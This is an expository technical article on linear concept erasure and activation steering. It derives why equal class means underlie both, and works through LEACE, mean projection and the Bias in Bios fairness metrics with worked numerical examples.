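# Equal class means as the shared condition for concept erasure and activation steering

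## Representations, class means and the two kinds of edit

Concept erasure and activation steering both edit the vectors that a neural network computes while it processes an input. Erasure changes the vectors so that a simple classifier can no longer recover some property of the input from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Steering changes them so that the network handles inputs of one class, such as toxic text, as it would handle inputs of another. In their simplest form, both edits must make the average vector the same in every class.

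### Vectors, labels and averages

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, or vector, into another. The vector that the network computes at a particular layer is the input's *representation* at that layer, written X. In BERT-base, a language model that many of the experiments use, X has 768 entries, so each representation is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A language model computes one such vector for every word or word fragment, so the experimenter has to pick one to stand for the whole text. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) uses the vector of the marker that opens the text for BERT, and the vector of the last word fragment for GPT-2 and Llama 2.

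In this literature, a concept is more or less anything about an input that a person can name. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, count behaviours, tasks, entities, pieces of knowledge and personality traits as concepts. The *concept label* Z records which class an input belongs to, say 0 for a biography of a man and 1 for a biography of a woman. The *class mean* μ_0 is the average representation of all inputs with Z = 0, and μ_1 is the average for Z = 1. The overall mean μ is the average of the class means, weighted by each class's share of the inputs. The *mean difference* δ = μ_1 − μ_0 is the vector from μ_0 to μ_1.

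Averages carry no information about spread. For that there is the *covariance matrix*,

Σ = E[(X − μ)(X − μ)ᵀ],

where E stands for the average over inputs. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates. The entry in row i and column j is positive if coordinates i and j tend to rise together, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The same formula restricted to one class, with that class's own mean in place of μ, gives the within-class covariance.

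An *affine map* multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix A and then adds a fixed vector b. It can shift, rotate, stretch or flatten a cloud of points, but it cannot bend it. Everything later depends on the fact that the average of AX + b is A times the average of X, plus b. This lets us calculate the class means after an affine edit from the class means before it, without using the individual data points.

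Researchers train a *linear probe* to test whether a concept is present in a representation. The probe computes a score wᵀx + b, a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates plus a constant, and predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate probe on each attention head (one of the parallel components inside a layer) of the language model LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. Many of the probes did no better than chance, which is 50 percent accuracy, while the best reached 83.3 percent.

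Training a probe means choosing w and b to minimise a *loss*, a number that measures how bad a score is given the true label. A loss is convex if the loss at any weighted average of two scores is never higher than the same weighted average of their losses. Its graph against the score is bowl-shaped or straight. Squared error is convex, and so is the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the true class. The count of mistakes is not convex, because it jumps between 0 and 1 as the score crosses the threshold.

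### Two aims that look opposed

One use of erasure is to make classifiers fairer. For example, a company that screens job applicants with a classifier may want it to ignore gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, split a trained classification network into an encoder and a final linear layer, insert the erasing edit between them, and retrain only the final layer. They reason that if no linear classifier can recover gender from the edited vectors, the final layer, which is linear, cannot rely on gender either. They add that preventing linear recovery correlates with the usual measures of fairness but does not guarantee good results on them.

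The other use is to test whether a model relies on a concept. A successful probe shows only that the representations contain the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore erased grammatical properties from BERT's representations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. With the target word left visible in the input, BERT's accuracy was about 94 percent. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) reduced it to 61.9 percent, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7 percent. A probe could also find the beginnings of phrases with 85.1 percent accuracy, compared with 59.3 percent from always guessing the more common class, but erasing that information did not hurt word prediction.

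Their result for dependency labels, which mark the grammatical relations between words, is much harder to interpret. Accuracy fell to 7.1 percent, but the erasure had removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions also lowered accuracy to 12.3 percent. An edit that large damages nearly everything, so the drop is weak evidence about any one concept. This is a good reason to prefer the smallest edit that erases the concept.

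Steering is meant to change what the model produces without retraining it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried it on seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Li and colleagues used it to get more truthful answers, and Singh and colleagues used it to get less toxic text.

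Toxicity is also the case in which the two aims seem to conflict. Singh and colleagues point out that erasing the concept of toxicity may leave a model unable to distinguish toxic text from harmless text, and that the model could then generate toxic text more often than before. Someone who wants a polite chatbot wants it to recognize rudeness but produce only harmless text.

The two edits conflict in their effects on behaviour, but much less in their mathematics. Erasure moves all the classes to a common mean, while steering moves one class's mean to that of the target class, which stays where it is. Both make the class means equal, and Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat a constant guess on any convex loss exactly when the class means are equal. A steered set of representations is therefore also erased, in the sense that a linear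 probe can no longer identify which vectors were originally toxic. The edits differ in where they put the shared mean. Steering puts it at the harmless mean in the hope that the rest of the network will respond as it does to harmless text, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Origins

Work on linear erasure began with word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed it. In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the hand-picked pairs with iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the direction it uses from the data, and repeats until no linear classifier succeeds. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, though a small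 nonlinear network still reached 85 percent. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues recast the task as a game between a linear predictor and a projection chosen to make it fail. They found that for linear regression the iterative method may remove more directions than necessary, since it is enough to remove the covariance between input and label, a single direction that for two classes is a multiple of the mean difference. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah and colleagues reported that one projection based on class means hid gender about as well as the 35 rounds.

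Steering researchers arrived at the mean difference by trial. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, first searched for vectors that made GPT-2 reproduce given sentences. They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive reviews and for 100 negative reviews, subtracted one average from the other, and added the difference to flip the sentiment of new sentences. Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used the difference in activations between two prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. Panickssery and colleagues averaged such differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Their results were good but uneven. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the matching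 answer from 0.57 to 0.83, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy.

Li and colleagues compared two directions for shifting LLaMA-7B's representations, one along the weights of the probe and the other from the mean of false answers to the mean of true ones. On a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, the unedited model got 30.5 percent, the probe direction 34.8 and the mean difference 42.3. None of this early work explained why the mean difference should be the right choice, and Singh and colleagues supplied a derivation only in 2024. The mean difference remains the standard direction. For example, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the average difference between paired prompts as its canonical steering vector. Research on erasure has meanwhile moved towards nonlinear classifiers, as in Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), *Obliviator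 Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one nonlinear model for both erasure and steering.

### The Bios dataset and the true-positive-rate gap

Many erasure experiments use the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 short English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected the biographies by searching a public archive of web pages for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They inferred gender from the pronouns and acknowledge that this simplifies gender to two values. The task is to predict the occupation from the biography after removing the first sentence, which names the occupation.

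The usual measure of bias on this task is the true-positive-rate gap. For an occupation y and a gender g, the true positive rate TPR(g, y) is the share of people of that gender and occupation whom the classifier assigns to the right occupation. The gap is

Gap(g, y) = TPR(g, y) − TPR(other gender, y).

Suppose that 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and that a classifier recognises 60 percent of the women and 80 percent of the men. The gap in true positive rate for women is −0.2. The classifier finds 12 women and 64 men, so women are about 16 percent of the surgeons it finds, down from 20 percent of all the surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the rarer gender's share always shrinks in this way when it has the lower true positive rate. A recruiter who relies on the classifier therefore makes an existing imbalance worse.

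They also tried the obvious remedy of deleting first names and gendered pronouns. With a classifier that uses only which words occur, the correlation between the gap for women and the share of women in an occupation fell from 0.85 to 0.74. Most of the pattern survived because other words in a biography also correlate with gender, which is the practical reason to edit representations instead of text.

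Later papers combine the gaps into a single figure by squaring the gap for each occupation, averaging over the 28 and taking the square root. This root-mean-square gap gives rappers the same weight as professors. It needs to be read alongside accuracy, since a classifier that labels everyone a professor has no gap but is right only about 30 percent of the time. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied iterative nullspace projection to BERT's representations of the biographies, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095 and accuracy from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

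This gap does not match the condition on means, because it compares men and women *within* an occupation, while erasure in its basic form equalises the means over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender can be unrecoverable overall but still recoverable among nurses, for example. In their Bios experiments, they therefore trained each successive gender classifier on members of one randomly chosen occupation.

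### A running example in the plane

Real representations have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to follow the formulas. In this example, two equally common classes have means μ_0 = (0,0) and μ_1 = (2,0). Within each class, the covariance matrix is [[2,1],[1,1]], so the first coordinate has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1.

The overall mean is halfway between the class means, μ = (1,0), and the mean difference is δ = (2,0). The total covariance has two parts, the spread within the classes and the spread of the class means around μ. The class means lie at (−1,0) and (1,0) relative to μ. Multiplying either of these vectors by its own transpose gives [[1,0],[0,0]], so that is also the average of the two. Hence

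Σ = [[2,1],[1,1]] + [[1,0],[0,0]] = [[3,1],[1,1]].

The second coordinate has mean 0 in both classes, so it is useless to a linear probe by itself, but it helps when combined with the first. Suppose that both classes are normally distributed. If a probe uses only the first coordinate, the class means are 2 apart, the standard deviation within each class is √2, and the probe classifies about 76 percent of points correctly. If it uses the first coordinate minus the second, the means are still 2 apart, but the subtraction cancels some of the noise that the coordinates share, so the variance within each class falls from 2 to 2 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 1. Accuracy rises to about 84 percent, the best that any linear probe can do here. The best probe therefore points along (1,−1), while the mean difference points along (1,0). Li and colleagues compared these two kinds of direction in LLaMA.

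## Linear guardedness and its equivalence to equal class means

In the running example, the best linear probe classifies about 84 percent of points correctly. After a successful erasing edit, no linear probe should predict the label better than a guess made without seeing the representation. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues define this condition formally and prove that whether it holds depends only on the class means.

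### The best constant predictor

With k classes, a linear predictor computes one score per class,

η(x) = Wx + b,

where W has a row of weights for each class and b is a vector of k constants. With two classes a single score is enough, as in the probe wᵀx + b. L(η, z) is the loss of the scores η when the true class is z. If W = 0, the predictor gives every input the same scores, so it is constant.

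The best constant predictor depends only on how common each class is. For cross-entropy, it assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the inputs. With two equally common classes, its expected loss is log 2, or about 0.693. For squared error on a label coded as 0 or 1, it predicts the share of ones, p, and its expected loss is p(1 − p). Belrose and colleagues use the term *trivially attainable loss* for the lowest expected loss that a constant predictor can achieve.

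They then prove that the following conditions are equivalent, where the label indicator Z_j is 1 for inputs in class j and 0 otherwise.

1. X *linearly guards* Z. For every non-negative convex loss, no other representation would leave the best linear predictor with a higher expected loss.
2. For every non-negative convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.
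3. Every class has the same mean, so μ_j = μ for each class j.
4. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every label indicator, so Σ_XZ = 0.
5. Every linear predictor has the same expected scores in every class.

The theorem assumes that X has a finite mean and that every class has positive probability. Any finite dataset without an empty class meets both assumptions.

Conditions 1 and 2 are equivalent. If a representation is the zero vector for every input, every linear predictor is constant on it, so the lowest loss is the trivially attainable loss. No representation can be worse, because setting W = 0 makes a predictor constant on any representation. X is therefore among the worst possible representations exactly when no linear predictor on X beats the best constant.

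### Why equal means are enough

The proof that condition 3 implies condition 2 rests on Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average. Take any linear predictor η and any convex loss L, and look only at the inputs in class j. Jensen's inequality gives

E[L(η(X), j) | Z = j] ≥ L(E[η(X) | Z = j], j).

Because η is linear, its average score over class j is its score at the class mean,

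E[η(X) | Z = j] = Wμ_j + b.

If all the class means equal μ, this is the same vector c = Wμ + b for every class. Averaging the inequality over the classes then gives

E[L(η(X), Z)] ≥ E[L(c, Z)].

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs c for every input. That predictor is constant, so its loss is at least the trivially attainable loss. The loss of η is therefore also at least the trivially attainable loss.

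Moving every point to the mean of its class never increases a linear predictor's expected loss. If the class means coincide, all the points end up in the same place, so the predictor cannot distinguish the classes.

### Why equal means are necessary

For the opposite direction, it is enough to look at cross-entropy. Suppose that the best constant predictor also has the lowest cross-entropy of all linear predictors. The probability that a predictor assigns to class j is

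q_j = exp(η_j) / Σ_i exp(η_i),

and the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score η_j is q_j − Z_j. At the minimum, the derivatives of the expected loss with respect to b and W must be zero. For the constant b_j and the row of weights w_j, this means

E[q_j − Z_j] = 0 and E[(q_j − Z_j)X] = 0.

The predictor is constant, so q_j is the same for every input, and the equation for b_j gives q_j = p_j, where p_j is the probability of class j. The average of Z_jX is p_jμ_j, because Z_j is zero outside class j. The equation for w_j therefore becomes

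p_jμ − p_jμ_j = 0,

and since p_j is positive, μ_j = μ.

The same calculation gives the direction in which a probe's weights first move during training when the means differ. At the best constant predictor, the gradient of the loss with respect to w_j is −p_j(μ_j − μ), so the loss falls fastest if w_j moves along μ_j − μ. With two classes, this direction is parallel to the difference between the class means. In the running example, gradient descent from the best constant predictor first moves the probe along (1,0), although the probe ends up pointing along (1,−1).

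### Covariances and expected scores

The equivalence of conditions 3 and 4 takes one line. By the definition of covariance,

Cov(X, Z_j) = E[XZ_j] − E[X]E[Z_j] = p_jμ_j − p_jμ = p_j(μ_j − μ).

Since p_j is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when μ_j = μ. In the running example, Cov(X, Z_1) = ½[(2,0) − (1,0)] = (½,0), and Cov(X, Z_0) = (−½,0).

The identity needs a separate indicator for each class. Suppose we instead code three equally common age groups as −1, 0 and 1, and one coordinate of X is 1 in the youngest and oldest groups and 0 in the middle one. This coordinate has zero covariance with the numerical code, even though its group means differ. Its covariance with the indicator for the middle group is −2/9, which reflects that difference. Belrose and colleagues extend their method to numerical labels only for squared error, where zero covariance still means that the best linear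 predictor is constant.

Later work often starts from the covariance condition because it is easy to impose on an affine map. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) state the equivalence for squared error, then derive steering maps by specifying the covariance after the edit.

Condition 5 is also equivalent to equal class means. The expected scores in class j are Wμ_j + b, so equal means give equal expected scores. Conversely, if every linear predictor has the same expected scores in every class, then so does the predictor that outputs a single coordinate of x. This holds for each coordinate, so the class means are equal.

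### Losses that miss a difference in means

Testing for guardedness with a single convex loss can miss a difference in class means. For example, a loss that is always zero is convex, but every predictor is optimal for it, so it cannot reveal a difference. The theorem avoids this problem because condition 2 covers all convex losses. Cross-entropy is a safe choice for a test with one loss. Belrose and colleagues prove that equal class means are necessary for guardedness under any loss with bounded derivatives, provided that the derivative with respect to a wrong class's score is never zero and does not depend on which other class is the true one.

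The hinge loss, commonly used to train support vector machines, can fail in the same way as the zero loss. It is max(0, 1 − ys), where s is the score and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Suppose that 90 percent of inputs belong to class A (y = +1), half of them at x = 0 and half at x = 2, while all of class B is at x = 2. The class means are then 1 for A and 2 for B. A constant score of +1 gives a loss of 0 on class A and 2 on class B, for an average of 0.2. No predictor can improve on this. At x = 0 the loss is already zero, and at x = 2 the inputs in class A outnumber those in class B by 45 to 10, so lowering the score there would add more loss on class A than it removes on class B.

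Cross-entropy does detect the difference between the class means. The best constant predictor has a loss of about 0.325, and linear predictors can get arbitrarily close to 0.261. The hinge loss would also detect the difference if the classes were equally common, because its gradient at a constant score of zero would then be proportional to the mean difference. When one class is rare, however, a support vector machine's failure to beat a constant predictor is poor evidence that the means are equal.

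### A threshold that is right 90 percent of the time

Jensen's inequality requires a convex loss, and the count of mistakes is not convex. The theorem is therefore much weaker than its usual summary, that no linear classifier beats chance.

Suppose two equally common classes are represented by a single coordinate. In class A, the coordinate is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. In class B, it is −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1. The mean of class A is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and the mean of class B is also 0, so the representation linearly guards the label. Yet a classifier that predicts A for positive values and B for negative ones is right 90 percent of the time.

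Under convex losses, this classifier does worse than a constant score because its few mistakes are very large. If class A is coded as +1 and class B as −1, and x is the score, the squared error is 0 for nine inputs in ten and 100 for the tenth. The average is 10, compared with 1 for a constant score of 0. Cross-entropy is about 1.18 for the score x and 0.69 for the constant. Smaller weights do not beat the constant either, because the expected squared error for the score wx is 1 + 9w², which is lowest at w = 0.

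The threshold's accuracy can be raised from 90 percent to any level below 100 percent. If the rare value has probability p and lies at −(1 − p)/p in class A, the class means are still equal and the threshold is right with probability 1 − p. Perfect accuracy is impossible because all of class A would then lie on one side of the threshold and all of class B on the other, so their means could not be equal.

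The effect does not require outliers, though they make it larger. Suppose both classes are normally distributed with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 in class A and 3 in class B. A classifier that predicts A below 1.57 and B above it is right about 62 percent of the time, because class B has more points far to the right.

Belrose and colleagues write in their abstract that LEACE "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept". This is too strong if detecting a concept means classifying it with better accuracy than chance. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) states the guarantee more carefully, saying that no linear predictor can improve on the best constant predictor under convex losses.

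The usual way of training a probe would not find the 90 percent threshold. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that minimising the number of mistakes directly is NP-hard even for linear rules, which means roughly that nobody knows a fast method that works in general. People therefore minimise a convex loss instead, hoping that this also reduces the number of mistakes. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) shows that this can fail even when an accurate linear predictor exists, and the threshold example is an extreme case of this failure.

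That is some comfort if the only worry is a downstream model trained with logistic regression, but much less if a person is looking for the concept and can try different thresholds along a promising direction. It also makes the standard audit uninformative. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that equal means do not force the area under the ROC curve to 0.5 for every linear score. This area is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. A logistic probe that fits the erased data optimally still gets exactly 0.5 on those data, because its score is constant. In the threshold example, the score x gets 0.81.

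*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* had already addressed the sensitivity of means to outliers. In it, Haghighatkhah and colleagues judged projections by how many mistakes the best linear classifier must make, and proposed the Tukey median as an alternative to the mean. A Tukey median is a point chosen to maximize the smallest number of data points in any half-space with that point on its boundary. In the threshold example, projecting along the mean difference does nothing because the means already coincide, but the medians are at +1 and −1, so projecting along their difference removes the coordinate and the label information it carries.

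Haghighatkhah and colleagues prove that after such a projection in d dimensions, every linear classifier makes at least n/(d + 1) mistakes, where n is the size of the smaller class. For BERT's 768 dimensions, this is 1/769 of the smaller class, or about 0.13 percent, which is too low to guarantee erasure. They also construct datasets on which no single projection can force many more mistakes than that. They recommend using the mean in practice because the Tukey median is slow to compute in high dimensions. On their word embeddings, equalising the means reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to 50.6 percent, but this near-chance result depended on the embeddings and does not follow from the theorem.

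### Equal expected scores and equal decisions

Belrose and colleagues call condition 5 *statistical parity*. The name is misleading for readers who know it from research on fairness, where it usually refers to decisions. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, use the related name demographic parity and define it by the rate of positive decisions,

P(f(X) > 0 | group 1) = P(f(X) > 0 | group 2).

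A lender who approves everyone with a positive score satisfies this if both classes have the same approval rate. In the threshold example, the average score is 0 in both classes, but the lender would approve 90 percent of class A and 10 percent of class B.

Changing the cutoff changes these rates but not the difference in average scores. With a cutoff of 5, the lender approves nobody in class A and 10 percent of class B. With a cutoff of −5, it approves 90 percent of class A and everyone in class B. Lohaus and colleagues identified this problem in methods for training fair classifiers that replace each decision with the linear score behind it, because decisions are hard to optimise. The resulting constraint does not depend on the classifier's intercept. Lohaus and colleagues show that a classifier can satisfy it perfectly and still make highly unfair decisions.

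One such method comes from *Fairness Constraints* (2015), which measures unfairness by the covariance between group membership and the signed distance from the decision boundary. The paper also claims that this covariance is approximately zero in a large enough sample if both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. This is not true in general. Suppose the scores in one group are −1 and 1, equally often, and those in the other are −1 and 3, equally often. Half of each group gets a positive decision, but the average scores are 0 and 1, so the covariance is not zero.

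Equal decision rates for every linear classifier would be a much stronger condition than equal means. Every weighted sum of the coordinates would need to have the same distribution in both classes, not just the same average. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, the two classes would then have the same distribution. So if two classes are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the label with better than 50 percent accuracy, no nonlinear classifier can either. The popular summary of linear guardedness, taken literally, therefore describes complete erasure.

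### Earlier definitions and what the theorem added

The term is older than the theorem and originally referred to accuracy. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) called a set of vectors linearly guarded if no linear classifier could predict the label better than guessing the most common class. This definition neither implies equal class means nor follows from them. The threshold example has equal means but is not guarded in this sense. The hinge-loss example is guarded even though its means differ, because always guessing class A is right 90 percent of the time and no classifier can do better.

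Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, defined guardedness using information instead of accuracy. Their measure, *V-information*, is the lowest cross-entropy that a family of predictors V can reach without the representation, minus the lowest it can reach with it. If the V-information is below ε, the representation is ε-guarded. This definition allows for partial erasure, which the one in *LEACE* does not. Belrose and colleagues show that if cross-entropy is the only loss, the *LEACE* definition is equivalent to being ε-guarded for every positive ε.

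Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell already noticed that low information does not directly imply low accuracy. They illustrate this with a model that always gives the correct one of two equally common labels a probability just above one half, so its cross-entropy is close to log 2 but it is never wrong. Their conclusion is right, but the illustration does not quite establish it. Multiplying the model's weights by a large number would push its probabilities towards 1 and its loss towards 0, so the family as a whole could extract all the information. The threshold example avoids this problem because no rescaling of the score improves on the constant prediction.

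They therefore added a second definition, based on accuracy, and used it to bound differences in decisions. Suppose the two classes are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the label with accuracy above ½ + ε. If a linear classifier gives positive decisions to a fraction a of one class and b of the other, guessing the class from those decisions succeeds with probability ½ + |a − b|/2. This can't exceed ½ + ε, so |a − b| is at most 2ε. Their measure adds the gap in positive decisions to the equal gap in negative ones, so its bound is 4ε. In the threshold example, ε is 0.4 and each gap is 0.8, so the sum of 1.6 equals the bound. The bound covers only two-way decisions, and they show that a classifier with more than two outputs can leak the concept through its choices.

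Before 2023, researchers could define guardedness but had to check it by training probes. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, for example, erased gender from BERT's representations of the Bios biographies with a projection found by adversarial training, and reported that their linear models beat the accuracy of guessing the majority by no more than 2 percent. Such a result leaves open whether a better probe would have succeeded. Belrose and colleagues replaced the search over probes with a comparison of the average representation in each class. If the averages are equal, guardedness holds for every linear predictor and every convex loss.

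He and colleagues stress that an eraser fitted to one sample guarantees equal class means only on that sample, and that the means will usually differ a little on new inputs. Checking that a probe performs at chance on the fitting data therefore verifies the calculation, but testing for leakage requires fresh data.

The theorem also showed that projection along the mean difference guarantees linear guardedness, as do suitable versions of fair PCA and of spectral attribute removal, which projects out the directions of the cross-covariance. The inventors of these older methods had not been able to prove this. Because many different edits make the class means equal, Belrose and colleagues could then look for the one that changes the representations least.

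## Erasure as moving every class to a common mean

An affine edit with matrix P replaces each representation x with Px + b. Adding b leaves covariances alone, so the covariance between the edited representation and the label indicators is

Cov(PX + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ.

Linear guardedness is equivalent to zero covariance, so the edit achieves it exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. As Belrose and colleagues note, this means that the null space of P (the vectors P sends to zero) must contain every column of Σ_XZ. Column j is p_j(μ_j − μ), so P must send the difference between each class mean and the overall mean to zero. With two classes, the condition is Pδ = 0.

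With k classes, the columns of Σ_XZ sum to zero because the overall mean is the weighted average of the class means. The columns therefore span at most k − 1 dimensions, so an affine edit never has to delete more than k − 1 dimensions.

The condition constrains only what P deletes. In the running example δ = (2,0), so Pδ = 0 means that the first column of P is zero:

P = [[0,a],[0,c]].

The numbers a and c can be anything. If we choose b = μ − Pμ = (1,0), which keeps the overall mean in place, the edited point is (1 + ax₂, cx₂). Both class means are then (1,0), because x₂ averages 0 in both classes. Even a = c = 0 is allowed, although it sends every input to (1,0) and so erases all other information along with the concept.

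To choose among these edits, we can compare their edit costs. The first coordinate changes by x₁ − 1 − ax₂, whose mean square is 3 − 2a + a², and the second by (1 − c)x₂, whose mean square is (1 − c)². The total is

2 + (a − 1)² + (c − 1)².

Any other choice of b would add the squared distance between the old and new overall means.

### Mean projection and spectral attribute removal

The older methods in this family are orthogonal projections, which remove a direction and leave everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Mean projection, the method of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, removes the direction of the mean difference:

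x − δ · δᵀx/(δᵀδ).

In the running example, this gives (0, x₂), or (1, x₂) once we restore the overall mean. With the mean restored, a = 0 and c = 1, so the cost is 3. Without restoring the mean, the cost is 4, the same as for collapsing every point onto μ.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), by Shao, Ziser and Cohen, applies a singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ. This gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly they covary with the labels, and SAL projects out the first n, a number the user chooses. Belrose and colleagues point out that linear guardedness is guaranteed if n equals the rank of Σ_XZ, a version they call full-rank SAL. With a smaller n, some class means can still differ. With two classes, the rank is one and full-rank SAL is the same as mean projection.

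*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) applies mean projection to many classes by taking one direction per class, from the mean of all the other inputs to the mean of that class. The paper describes this method as a heuristic, in contrast to LEACE, which has a proof. But a lemma in a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, shows that column j of Σ_XZ equals the direction for class j multiplied by the variance of the indicator Z_j. Projecting out all the directions together therefore removes the same subspace as full-rank SAL and gives the same guarantee as LEACE.

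### Deriving LEACE

Researchers had favoured orthogonal projections because they move each point to the nearest point in a given subspace. But the null-space condition does not determine which subspace that should be, so Belrose and colleagues minimised the size of the edit over all matrices that satisfy the condition.

The problem splits into one regression per coordinate. After centring X, row i of P gives the new coordinate i as a weighted sum uᵀX, which must be uncorrelated with the label. Among the sums that meet this condition, we need the one with the smallest mean squared difference from the old coordinate X_i. Each row can be chosen independently, so giving more weight to errors in some coordinates doesn't change the solution. The same map minimises the mean squared change to X for every norm that comes from an inner product, including the usual Euclidean norm.

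Whitening turns the regressions into orthogonal projections. Let W = Σ^(−1/2) and Y = W(X − μ), so that Y has identity covariance. The covariance of two weighted sums uᵀY and vᵀY is then uᵀv, so they are uncorrelated exactly when u and v are perpendicular. The covariance of Y with the labels is WΣ_XZ, so a weighted sum of Y is uncorrelated with the labels if its weights are perpendicular to the columns of WΣ_XZ. Projecting the weights of any sum orthogonally onto the space perpendicular to those columns gives the closest such sum.

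LEACE thus whitens the data, projects out the columns of WΣ_XZ, and reverses the whitening. If Π is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by those columns, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ).

Here W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which is the ordinary inverse if Σ is invertible. If some direction has no variance, W is the pseudoinverse of Σ^(1/2), and LEACE does not change that direction.

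With two classes, every column of WΣ_XZ is a multiple of Wδ, so Π = Wδδᵀ W/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Substituting this and using W² = Σ⁻¹ gives

r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The vector Σ⁻¹δ is the direction of the best least-squares probe. LEACE scores each point with this probe and then moves the point along the mean difference until its score equals that of the overall mean. It therefore uses both the probe direction and the mean difference, which Li and colleagues compared as alternatives for steering.

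In the running example,

Σ⁻¹ = ½[[1,−1],[−1,3]], Σ⁻¹δ = (1,−1), δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 2.

The score of a point is x₁ − 1 − x₂, and LEACE subtracts half of it times (2,0):

r(x) = (x₁ − (x₁ − 1 − x₂), x₂) = (1 + x₂, x₂).

This is the edit with a = c = 1, which has the lowest possible cost, 2.

### Why the oblique map is cheaper

LEACE's matrix is a projection, since applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. It is usually *oblique*, meaning that it doesn't move points at right angles to the subspace where they land. In the running example, every point moves horizontally onto a diagonal line.

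Mean projection replaces x₁ with its average, 1. LEACE replaces it with 1 + x₂, the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂. Since x₂ has the same mean in both classes, so does the guess. The guess keeps the part of x₁ that x₂ can predict, which has variance 1, so the mean squared change is 2 with LEACE and 3 with mean projection.

For any two classes, the edit costs are

LEACE: δᵀδ/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), mean projection: δᵀΣδ/(δᵀδ),

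assuming that both keep the overall mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the first is never larger. They are equal only when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, which means that the coordinate along δ is uncorrelated with every coordinate perpendicular to it. There is then nothing from which to guess the deleted coordinate.

LEACE moves points less on average than an orthogonal projection does, but its oblique map can lengthen individual vectors. In the running example, the point (1,1) moves to (2,1), so its distance from the mean at (1,0) grows from 1 to √2. In early experiments that applied LEACE at many layers, Belrose and colleagues found that the vectors at certain layers of some models kept growing until the output was no longer a number. SAL never caused this, because it uses an orthogonal projection, which cannot lengthen a vector.

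They compared the total variance before and after the edit and, if it had grown, mixed the LEACE matrix with the SAL matrix until the two variances matched. The mixture still erases the concept, since any weighted sum of matrices that satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0 satisfies it too. This fix worked, but in exact arithmetic the variance shouldn't grow on the data used for fitting, because each new coordinate is a least-squares approximation to the old one and can't have a larger variance. The growth probably came from rounding errors, or from inputs unlike those used for the fit.

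### Erasure when the labels are known

LEACE needs labels for fitting, but afterwards it edits inputs whose class is unknown. If we know the class of each input at the time of editing, we can shift each class as a block:

X′ = X + (P(Z=1) − Z)δ,

where P(Z=1) is the share of class 1. With p for this share, class 0 moves by pδ and class 1 by −(1 − p)δ, so both means land on μ. This is oracle erasure, and its cost is p(1 − p)δᵀδ.

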